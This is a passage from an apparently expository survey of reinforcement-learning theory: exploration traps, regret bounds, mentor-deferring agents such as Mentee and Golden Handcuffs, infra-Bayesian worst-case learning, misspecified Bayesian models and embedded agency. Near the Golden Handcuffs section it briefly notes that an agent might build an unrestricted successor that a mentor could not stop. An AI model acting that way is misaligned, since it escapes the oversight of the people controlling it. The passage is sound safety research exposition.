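The result assumes that the agent's value in μ does not approach 1, a condition called No Heaven. An agent that already received almost full reward forever could stop exploring, because nothing it might discover would be much better. The agents constructed by then, including BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq, try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

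Suppose that in some recurring situation, a certain plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent carries it out. The agent would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and would survive infinitely many with probability 0. So either the agent is eventually destroyed, or such opportunities stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second case incapacitated because, they argue, any advanced agent acting freely in the real world has some way to destroy itself. That label may be too harsh, since an agent that had securely fenced off every cliff would also fit the definition.

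For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem covers only opportunities that recur a positive fraction of the time. It holds for any event, not just the agent's destruction, so an agent that keeps having opportunities to cause a disaster for other people will eventually cause one.

AIQI's constant rate of random actions leads to the same result more directly. With two actions and τ = 1/10,000, AIQI has at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of stepping off at each moment at the edge. After 20,000 such moments, the probability that it has fallen is at least 63%.

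The argument depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment, including ones where jumping off a cliff leads to paradise. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could not rule out that he was missing something wonderful. An agent can likewise decide not to jump if it considers a narrower class of environments or weighs such possibilities by their probability. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring. Catt and colleagues cite the result as a reason to judge Self-AIXI by its convergence to AIXI rather than by asymptotic optimality.

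Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author, gave blunter advice in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, writing that exploration is not safe, so a person or another trusted party should do it instead. The paper presents an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to let the mentor choose the action when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor would do. When Mentee chooses the action itself, it maximizes expected reward in its own mixture. In the limit it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor approaches zero.

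This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, since a poor mentor sets a low standard, but it does not require Mentee to try everything. Part of the problem becomes choosing a mentor who can explore without causing a disaster. Mentee's own choices still depend on its prior, so it can enter a trap when it acts for itself, just as AIXI can.

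## Regret bounds and guarantees against the worst case

Asymptotic optimality doesn't limit how much reward an agent loses while it learns, and it ignores what the agent lost by entering a trap. Regret counts both. The regret of a policy π in an environment μ after $T$ steps is the expected total reward of the best policy for μ, minus the expected total reward of π, when both start from the beginning:

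$$R_T(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big]$$

This version has no discounting. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per step approaches zero. For example, a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.1% of the reward at stake.

### Average regret and worst-case regret

The agent does not know μ, so a useful bound has to cover every environment in its class. Bayesian regret is the average over the class, weighted by the prior. Worst-case regret is the highest regret in any single environment:

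$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, R_T(\pi,\nu) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\nu} R_T(\pi,\nu)$$

The policy with the highest expected total reward in the mixture also has the lowest Bayesian regret, because the first term in the definition of regret is the same for all policies. Worst-case regret can rank policies differently. The two-world example shows this if we measure regret as lost value, with weights of 0.9 on world A and 0.1 on world B:

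| Policy | Regret in A | Regret in B | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 0 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Safe action | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Risky with probability 0.2, otherwise safe | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Test, then choose | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The test has the lowest average regret and the lowest worst-case regret. Without it, the risky action has the lowest average and the random mixture has the lowest worst case. Changing the weights changes the average but not the worst case, which depends on which environments are in the class, however improbable they are.

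### Two levers

In some classes of environments, every policy has high worst-case regret. Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, retold here with two levers, is the simplest case. In the first world, the left lever leads to heaven (a reward of 1 forever) and the right lever to hell (0 forever). The second world swaps the two outcomes.

Let $p$ be the probability that a policy pulls the left lever first. Its regret is $(1-p)T$ in the first world and $pT$ in the second. These add up to $T$, so at least one is $T/2$ or more. After a million steps, every policy has regret of at least 500,000 in one of the two worlds.

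A lopsided prior can make the Bayesian regret much smaller. If the prior puts a weight of 0.99 on the first world, an agent that always pulls the left lever has a Bayesian regret of $0.01T$, but its regret in the second world is still $T$.

Any class that contains both worlds has the same problem, including the class of all computable environments. A worst-case regret bound can therefore grow more slowly than $T$ only if the class excludes such pairs of worlds, the agent gets outside help, or we compare the agent with something less demanding than the best policy.

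### What no-trap assumptions buy

Most of the literature excludes the pairs. Some authors assume that the agent is periodically reset to its starting state. Others assume a communicating Markov decision process, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The diameter $D$ of such a process is the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another when it follows the fastest policy for doing so.

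In 2010, Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published a classical bound for this setting. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret of their algorithm UCRL2 is, with high probability, at most of order

$$D\,S\sqrt{A\,T}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a regret of lower order than $\sqrt{DSAT}$. For a process with a diameter of 10, 20 states and 2 actions, the expression above comes to about 0.28 per step after a million steps and 0.028 after a hundred million.

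The diameter shows how much the guarantee depends on the assumption. Suppose heaven and hell each have an exit back to the levers that opens with probability one in a million at each step. The two-lever world is now communicating, but its diameter is about a million. With three states and two actions, the expression exceeds $T$ for about the first $10^{13}$ steps, so it guarantees nothing during that time. If the exits never open, the diameter is infinite and there is no bound.

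Learning can also be slow in environments without traps. Suppose an agent gets rewards only after it types a 20-bit password, one bit per step, and a wrong password returns it to the start. The agent needs about 500,000 attempts on average, or ten million steps. The environment has a short description and every mistake is reversible, but the agent can only guess. The bound reflects this because it grows with the number of states, and each partly typed password is a separate state.

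### Optimistic agents

UCRL2 picks the decision process that offers the most reward among those that fit its data reasonably well, and acts optimally for it. The agent does well if that process is correct and gets evidence against it otherwise. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) extended this idea to environments that may depend on the whole history.

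Their simplest agent has a finite class of $N$ deterministic environments, one of which is the true environment μ. It picks the environment and policy that together have the highest value, follows that policy until a percept contradicts the environment, then discards the environment and picks again. Until a contradiction occurs, the agent receives exactly the rewards it expected. These are at least as good as the best attainable in μ, because μ was also a candidate.

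Serious errors can therefore occur only shortly before a contradiction, and there can be at most $N-1$ contradictions. On the scale where values lie between 0 and 1, the agent's value is within ε of the best attainable from its present history except on at most

$$(N-1)\,\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, each contradiction accounts for at most 230 steps, so a class of 1,000 environments allows about 230,000 bad steps.

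Realistic classes of environments are far larger, so Sunehag and Hutter also let the agent rule out many environments at once. They build environments from laws, each of which predicts some features of the next percept. Suppose an environment has 20 binary features with fixed but unknown values. There are about a million such environments, but only 40 laws, one for each possible value of each feature. The agent discards at most 20 laws, so the limit on bad steps falls from about 240 million to about 4,600.

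In the two-lever example, this agent considers two environments that each offer full reward, and it has to pick one arbitrarily. If it picks the wrong one, it makes one error, discards that environment and stays in hell, where every action counts as optimal. The agent satisfies the bound with only one error, although its regret is $T$.

Sunehag and Hutter warn that their bounds "do not directly guarantee good performance", and that an agent could destroy itself and be optimal from then on. Aiming only for the fewest errors can therefore be a very bad idea. They argue that designers should also require the agent to choose rationally. For example, an agent has no reason to explore an option worth between 0 and 0.3 when another is certainly worth at least 0.7, yet some agents with separate exploration phases would explore it because its value is more uncertain.

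This standard of rationality still permits optimism. An optimistic agent prefers an option worth between 0.2 and 0.85 to one worth between 0.7 and 0.8, because the first might turn out better. A Bayesian with uniform beliefs over those ranges would value the options at 0.525 and 0.75 and choose the second. The optimist's choice makes sense if the agent can switch after a disappointment, but a trap prevents it from switching.

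They also consider an agent that first rules out every action that leads to disaster in some environment in its class, and is optimistic about the rest. In the two-lever example, this agent would rule out both actions and then have to reconsider them.

### Asking for help

A mentor who knows which lever is safe would solve the problem. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved a regret bound for an agent that can ask such a mentor what to do. They define regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each runs separately from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$, which includes all the reward it lost because of its first mistake.

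The agent uses a default rule to predict the mentor's action. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for a similar state in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If no such state is close enough, it asks for help. This method assumes local generalization, which means that applying advice from one state in another introduces an error at most proportional to the distance between them.

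If each state is a point in $n$ dimensions, the regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

Both shrink toward zero relative to $T$ as $T$ grows, but very slowly when $n$ is large. Ignoring constants, the agent asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. The agent must also be able to measure distances between states perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, who may be far from optimal.

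### Golden Handcuffs

Golden Handcuffs, an agent design from April 2026, uses a universal prior to decide when to hand control to a mentor. Rewards in the actual environment lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designers choose. After a long run of good rewards, the agent avoids unfamiliar plans because they might lead to $-L$.

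At each step $t$ when no mentor already has control, the agent does the following:

1. It calculates the highest value any policy has in its mixture ξ. If this is −1 or less, a mentor takes over.
2. Otherwise, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, it picks a mentor at random and gives that mentor control for $\frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$ steps. This is how the agent explores.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action that is Bayes-optimal in ξ.

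Suppose the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ at every step from now on. The best it can expect is a reward of 1 in all other cases, so its value is at most

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 - pL = 1 - (L+1)p$$

This is −1 or less if $p$ is at least $2/(L+1)$. With $L = 999$, a probability of 0.2% is enough to bring in a mentor.

The first theorem about this agent concerns the gap at each step between the agent's value and that of the best mentor from the same history, counting only mentors that the agent picks with some minimum probability. Over $T$ steps, the expected sum of the squared gaps grows at most as $T^{2/3}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average squared gap approaches zero. The theorem assumes that μ has positive weight in the prior and never gives a negative reward.

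Exploration can take up most of the agent's time for a long while. With γ = 0.99, the agent has a 1% chance at its millionth step of starting a 230-step mentor session, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. By step $10^{12}$, this share falls to about 4%.

The comparison starts from the agent's own history, so it forgives earlier disasters, as asymptotic optimality does. Protection against traps has to come from the second theorem, which is about safety. Let $E$ be any event that a program can recognize from the agent's history, and let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest such program in bits. There is a constant $C$ such that if

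$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the agent's own optimizing policy never takes an action that triggers $E$ until a mentor has triggered it.

The proof relies on the universal prior including, for every event $E$, environments that behave as the agent's experience suggests until $E$ happens and then give a reward of $-L$ forever. Good rewards before $E$ are not evidence against these environments. Describing the switch takes about $K(E)$ bits plus a constant, so right after $E$ the agent would assign endless punishment a probability of at least about $2^{-K(E)-C}$. If $L$ is large enough, an action that triggers $E$ has a value of −1 or less. The optimizing policy acts only when some action is worth more than −1, and it takes the best one, so it never chooses to trigger $E$.

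In the two-lever example, "the agent has pulled a lever" is a simple event of this kind. If $L$ is large enough, a mentor has to make the first pull, so the agent is as safe as that mentor's choice.

For a 20-bit event, $L$ must be at least $2^{20}$, or about a million, times $2^C$. The constant $C$ depends on the universal machine, and the theorem does not specify its value. If $C$ were 100, $L$ would have to be at least about $10^{36}$. Twenty bits is also very short for a description of a catastrophe. If the program that recognizes the event were 1,000 bytes long, $L$ would have to be at least $2^{8000}$.

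Large values of $L$ weaken the performance theorem, because its bound includes the term $6(L+1)^2\,T^{2/3}$. Each squared gap is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative until this term falls below $T$. Even if $C$ were 0, with $L = 2^{20}$ that would take about $3 \times 10^{38}$ steps. The actual agent may do much better than the bound, but the two theorems together guarantee little within any realistic lifetime.

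The agent defers for safety on only finitely many steps, and the expected number is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$. For $L = 2^{20}$, γ = 0.99 and a prior weight of $2^{-100}$ on μ, the bound is about 7 billion steps.

The designers list several other limits. The agent is incomputable. It treats good and bad novelties alike, so the safety theorem also rules out results that would take more skill than any mentor has. The mentors must never cause the catastrophe, even in situations that another policy created. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

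The theorem also covers only events $E$ that show up in the agent's history of actions and percepts, so it does not cover a disaster that leaves no trace there.

### Worst cases over a set of models

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, lets a hypothesis give a credal set where a Bayesian hypothesis would give an exact probability for each percept. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) defines a credal set as a closed convex set of probability distributions. The agent evaluates each action under the distribution in the set that is worst for that action, then takes the action with the best worst case.

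Suppose half the balls in one urn are red, and the share in a second urn is unknown. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour gives red a probability of 0.5 in both urns, and so is indifferent between betting on the first urn and the second. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they choose. An agent that allows any probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7 in the second urn has the same preference, because it values a bet on either colour there at 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the first urn.

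The main advantage is that the agent's class of models need not contain an exact description of the world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but the people around it are harder to predict and may react to what it did earlier. A model can leave their behaviour partly unspecified. The true environment then only has to be consistent with some model in the class, meaning that its probabilities always lie within the sets of probabilities that model allows.

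Appel and Kosoy define regret against a model $M$ by comparing the agent with the best worst-case reward that $M$ guarantees:

$$\max_{\theta \text{ consistent with } M}\Big(T \cdot \max_a \min_{P \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_\theta^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big]\Big)$$

Here θ is the true environment, and $M(a)$ is the set of distributions that the model allows after action $a$. An agent with low regret against every model earns at least about as much per step as the most favourable true model guarantees. It may still earn far less than the best policy for θ. Appel and Kosoy chose this standard partly because comparing the agent with the best action in hindsight can make regret grow exponentially with episode length.

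The weaker standard does not solve the two-lever problem. If the only model allows either lever to lead to either outcome, the guaranteed reward is 0 and every policy has zero regret, even one that ends in hell. If the class contains a separate model for each world, every policy again has regret of at least $T/2$ against one of them. More generally, a wider set of possible worlds is more likely to include the true one, but it guarantees less reward.

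For tasks divided into $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with a reset between episodes, Appel and Kosoy obtained a regret of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ up to logarithmic factors. The resets prevent any trap from lasting beyond an episode. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, but Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case where an agent can learn in polynomial time. This case is a bandit problem, in which the same choices are available in every round. The reward is a linear function of the choice and the outcome, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome by linear equations.

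A simple version of Kosoy and Pathak's learner repeats one choice for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the set of outcomes the learner currently allows for, it enlarges the set. It then makes the choice with the best worst case over the current set. The set starts small, so the learner at first overestimates what each choice guarantees. This version has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and their main algorithm achieves order $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for any of them would also solve many other notoriously hard problems efficiently.

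### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this type. In one experiment, it chose between two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. At every step, an unknown mechanism resets the probability of a reward of 1, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4.

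The agent keeps choosing arm 2 even if arm 1 gives a reward more often for a long time, because the mechanism could change as soon as the agent switched. It can therefore lose up to 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, while an agent that always chose arm 1 could lose up to 0.5. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would also choose arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge.

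Another of their experiments included a trap. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In safe worlds that was all. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of giving −1,000 on each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent considered the worst case over safe and risky worlds, but used ordinary probabilities for which arm paid more often. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that started with a fixed probability of being in a risky world. The table shows the median regret over a run for agents that always took the action with the highest estimate:

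| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, which still had a median regret of 595.2. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose the worse arm 99 times.

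The Bayesian in this comparison could fail this badly only because its prior was very wrong. The reported regrets imply that the catastrophe had a probability of about 1% per pull, which lowers the average reward by 10 per pull. A Bayesian that knows which arm gives rewards more often would therefore avoid that arm if it assigned more than a 4% probability to being in a risky world. The experiment did not include a Bayesian with a moderate prior, such as 50%.

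Aryal and colleagues state that their regret bounds are linear in $T$, so the average loss per step need not approach zero. Their agent also handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change. It doesn't need to assign a probability to risky worlds, but its designers had to include those worlds in the set it considers. If the set had contained only safe worlds, the agent would have pulled the trapped arm as readily as the misinformed Bayesian did.

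## Worlds that the agent's model leaves out

Most of the learning guarantees in the last two sections assume that the true environment μ has positive weight in the agent's prior. Without this assumption, an agent can become certain of a wrong model and keep losing forever as a result, however much data it collects. This can happen with just two hypotheses about a coin. AIXI has the same problem, because its class of computable environments excludes any world that contains AIXI.

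### What survives without realizability

The theorem that a Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value in the mixture ξ does not mention μ, so it still holds. So does the earlier bound on prediction error, if we compare the agent with any environment ν in its class instead of with μ:

$$\ln \frac{1}{\xi(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n})} \;\le\; \ln \frac{1}{\nu(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n})} + \ln \frac{1}{w(\nu)}$$

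The left side is the agent's total log loss, which is large if the agent gave a low probability to what happened. It can exceed the log loss of ν by at most $\ln(1/w(\nu))$, whatever the world is like. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) therefore considers it misleading to say that AIXI assumes a computable world. AIXI's predictions are almost as good as those of any computable predictor even if the world is not computable.

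Matching the best model in the class helps little if all of them are bad. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the agent's weights may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may not match actual frequencies, and it may misidentify causes. The theorems about actions are even more fragile, because the self-optimizing theorem and the asymptotic optimality of Thompson sampling and Inq all require positive weight on μ. Demski and Garrabrant say it is unknown whether AIXI performs well without it.

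### Berk's theorem and a losing bet

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to a Bayesian's weights when every model is wrong. Under certain conditions, they end up confined to a particular set of models. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, state the result for independent observations and finitely many models. The weights concentrate on the models with the lowest relative entropy from the truth:

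$$D(\mu \,\|\, \nu) = \sum_x \mu(x) \ln \frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}$$

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sketches why the odds between two models come to favour the one closer to the true distribution. Each observation multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities the two models gave it. The average logarithm of this ratio equals the difference between the models' relative entropies from the true distribution, so the odds grow exponentially.

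The closest model can still be a bad one to act on. Suppose a coin lands heads 35% of the time, but the agent considers only two possibilities, 10% and 55%. The agent can bet on either side at even odds.

| Model | Relative entropy from the truth | Best bet according to the model | Gain per unit staked, according to the model | Actual gain per unit staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 10% | 0.23 | Tails | 0.80 | 0.30 |
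| Heads 55% | 0.08 | Heads | 0.10 | −0.30 |

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 55% model by 5.5, and each tail halves them. If the agent starts with equal weights and sees 35 heads in 100 tosses, it gives the 55% model odds of about 2.2 million to 1. It then bets on heads and loses an average of 0.30 per unit staked. If it had bet according to the model it rejected, it would have won an average of 0.30.

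The 10% model lost because it gave heads a low probability, and log loss is large when an outcome with a low predicted probability occurs. But the bet depends only on whether the probability of heads is above or below 50%, and the closer model is on the wrong side. This agent expects to gain 0.10 on every toss and never stops losing. Realizability would rule out such a lasting overestimate. Fudenberg and Lanzani's *Which misspecifications persist?* describes a similar conflict between fit and payoff in an evolutionary model, where a population can resist a new model that fits its data better because people who adopt that model earn less.

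If two models are equally close to the truth, the agent's weights on them may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two models, which put the probability of heads at 1/3 and 2/3. Each head doubles the odds on 2/3 and each tail halves them, so the logarithm of the odds is a random walk. With probability 1, the odds will exceed a million to one in favor of each model infinitely many times.

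### When actions determine the data

The agent's bets don't affect how the coin lands, but in most environments the agent's actions affect what it sees and therefore which model is closest. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to this case. The weights concentrate on models that are nearly the closest given how often the agent has taken each action so far.

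For example, suppose the left and right levers each pay 1 with probability 0.3. The agent considers two models. In one, the left lever pays with probability 0.8 and the right with 0.2, and in the other the numbers are reversed. If the agent favours the first model, it pulls left. The left lever pays 30% of the time, which is closer to 0.2 than to 0.8, so the agent comes to favour the second model and starts pulling right. The right lever also pays 30% of the time, so the agent comes to favour the first model again and goes back to pulling left.

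Whatever its weights, the agent thinks the better of the two levers pays at least 0.5 on average. If there were a third lever that the agent knew paid 0.4 every time, it would never pull that lever. It would keep getting 0.3 per pull while expecting at least 0.5.

### Repairs for a wrong model

The influence of the prior usually fades as data accumulate, at least in statistical models with finitely many parameters. But more data generally do not correct a wrong model, as Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the available remedies. One remedy is to raise each model's probability for the data to a power below 1, called the learning rate, so that the evidence counts for less. This does not help the agent with the coin, because with a learning rate of 1/2 it still becomes equally sure of the 55% model after twice as many tosses, and then loses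 the same bets.

Bervoets and colleagues study an agent that moves its weights only part of the way toward those given by Bayes' rule, and takes smaller steps as data accumulate. They prove that its predictions converge to those of the best mixture of its models. In the coin example, the weights approach 5/9 on the 55% model and 4/9 on the 10% model. The agent then gives heads a probability of 35% and bets on tails. The proof assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution, so it does not cover environments that respond to the agent.

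Jewson also describes methods that judge models by a measure other than log loss. If we score the two coin models by the money their bets would lose, the 10% model scores better. But that model is only good for bets at even odds. If a bookmaker offered 4 units for every unit staked on heads, an agent using it would decline, although the bet is worth 0.75 per unit on average. An agent pulling levers also can't see what the other lever would have paid, which makes scoring models this way harder. Another response is to use the worst-case rules of infra-Bayesianism, which Aryal and colleagues motivate by the failure of realizability.

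Learning rates do help with a different failure, in which the closest model would be good to act on but the agent takes a very long time to find it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated a program that predicts a number from up to 50 or 100 other numbers. The outcome was 0.1 times the sum of four of these inputs, plus random noise. The program's models all assumed that the noise had the same variance for every data point. In fact, about half of the points had no noise, with every input and the outcome exactly 0, and the rest had twice the noise variance used in a control experiment where the models were correct.

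Bayesian updating did worse with the noiseless points, even though they lie exactly on the line that the program should learn. The model closest to the truth in relative entropy has the right four inputs and makes the best predictions. In the control experiment, Bayesian updating found this model and predicted very well. With the noiseless points, it favoured models with many irrelevant inputs, predicted badly and underestimated its errors. It recovered only with very large samples, and it needed more data with 100 inputs than with 50.

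Grünwald and van Ommen trace the problem to the program's mixing of many complicated models, which gave it a lower log loss than the best single model but larger squared errors. Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate from the data. In a simpler illustration with 100 data points, it chose a rate of about 0.4. SafeBayes did nearly as well as ordinary updating when the models were correct and far better when they were not. Grünwald and van Ommen concede that they chose a particularly nasty case and that further study is needed to determine how often such failures occur in real data.

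### Small worlds

The agent with two models of the coin satisfies every condition of Savage's 1954 theorem, which requires coherent preferences but not a correct list of possibilities. Savage discussed this difficulty using two proverbs. Taken literally, "Look before you leap" means considering every policy for the rest of your life, in light of everything that might happen, and choosing one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", since nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. People have to leave some decisions until later, as in the second proverb, about crossing bridges when you come to them. They therefore apply the theory to small worlds, in which they isolate one decision and ignore most of the detail.

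Savage had no general test for whether a small world is good enough. A simplified model can satisfy all the conditions and still give different probabilities from a more detailed one.

The game theorist Ken Binmore argued in *Rational Decisions* (2009) that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds, where people can work out in advance how they would respond to any evidence. In a large world such as macroeconomics, something may happen that no hypothesis allowed for, and the theory has no rule for revising the list of hypotheses. Other Bayesians treat the restriction as practical and hold that people should approximate the probabilities they would have if they could think of everything. Jewson accepts that statisticians have to work with approximate models, but considers doing so meaningful only if the conclusions are close to those the ideal model would give.

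AIXI considers every policy for its whole life in every computable environment. Savage called this kind of planning "look before you leap" and thought it impossible for people. Yet even AIXI, which should be able to apply his theory to a large world if any agent can, leaves out the possible worlds that contain AIXI itself.

### An agent outside its world

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who looks at the screen and presses buttons but is outside the game. A complete model of a robot's world would have to describe the robot, including the model itself in full detail, so it could not fit inside the robot.

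AIXI has unlimited memory, but no program can compute its actions, so no program can simulate a world whose events depend on them. If two AIXI agents meet, each one's prior gives no weight to the environment it is in. Adding environments that contain AIXI to the class covered by the prior does not solve this, because the Bayes-optimal agent for the larger class is usually harder to compute than anything in that class. Demski and Garrabrant worry less that physics might be incomputable than that this theory defines rational action only for agents much bigger than their worlds.

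Another consequence is that AIXI cannot represent damage to its own hardware. AIXI always plans as if it will choose the best action later. Suppose a robot with unlimited computing power runs AIXI, and every morning it chooses a room for the day. The cool room gives a reward of 0.8 per step. The hot room has two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0, and the robot has learned which is which. But the heat disrupts its processor, so in that room it presses buttons at random.

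The robot values the hot room at 1 per step but gets 0.5. It goes back every day because its model correctly predicts what follows each action, so nothing it observes contradicts the model. The robot is wrong about which actions it will take, and AIXI has no beliefs about that.

In the best-known version of the problem, a robot of this kind might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. AIXI can consider environments in which all rewards are 0 after the anvil falls, so with a suitable prior it would avoid dropping the anvil. But it could not learn this from experience, because the first drop would destroy its computer.

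### Predicting one's own actions

An obvious repair is to have the agent predict its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analysed the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's universal prior to the whole history of actions and percepts as one sequence. Researchers had often assumed that this would fail, but had not proved it.

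Wyeth and Hutter showed that joint AIXI can fail to learn a trivial environment in which each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some infinite sequences of actions, it never becomes reliably certain that the next percept will match. The probability it assigns to the percepts so far shrinks toward zero, whereas the probability under AIXI's ordinary mixture stays above a fixed positive number. This happens because joint AIXI also weights hypotheses by how well they predict the actions, so a hypothesis that gets every percept right can lose weight if it predicts the actions badly.

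In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's actions come from outside its class of hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence of actions itself. The probabilities in Solomonoff's prior can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter found that rescaling them to add up to 1 partly fixes the problem, since joint AIXI then learns every deterministic computable environment whatever the actions are. Whether something similar holds for random environments is an open problem. None of these theorems covers damage to the agent's hardware.

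Self-prediction also makes it harder to evaluate actions that the agent expects not to take. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that can take either \$5 or \$10. If it is certain that it will take the \$5, the probability of any result given that it takes the \$10 is 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that relies on logical proofs may prove that taking the \$10 would yield nothing, on the grounds that it will not take the \$10 and a false statement implies anything. It then takes the \$5, which makes the proof correct.

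### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists studied agents that model one another long before AIXI researchers did. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that if Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game each give positive weight to the others' actual strategies, their play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the Bayes-optimal responses to beliefs about that class.

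*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the grain of truth problem with the prisoner's dilemma. The two players get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Consider the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The class includes a strategy that has no fixed round and never defects first. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class, so the class solves the problem on a small scale. If we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may fall outside the class.

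With richer classes, the players run into paradoxes. If two programs each simulate the other to predict its behavior, neither finishes. Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this problem. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does program $T$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where $T$ may consult the same oracle. It must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly $p$, in which case it may answer at random.

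A program can ask the oracle whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it. But if the oracle answers "yes" at random half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

Leike and colleagues used these oracles to define a class that contains all computable policies and the Bayes-optimal policies for a broad range of priors over the class. A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore give positive weight to a world that contains other agents just as powerful. Such agents may still explore too little to play well in an unknown game, for the same reason that AIXI does, but Leike and colleagues proved that agents that use Thompson sampling converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

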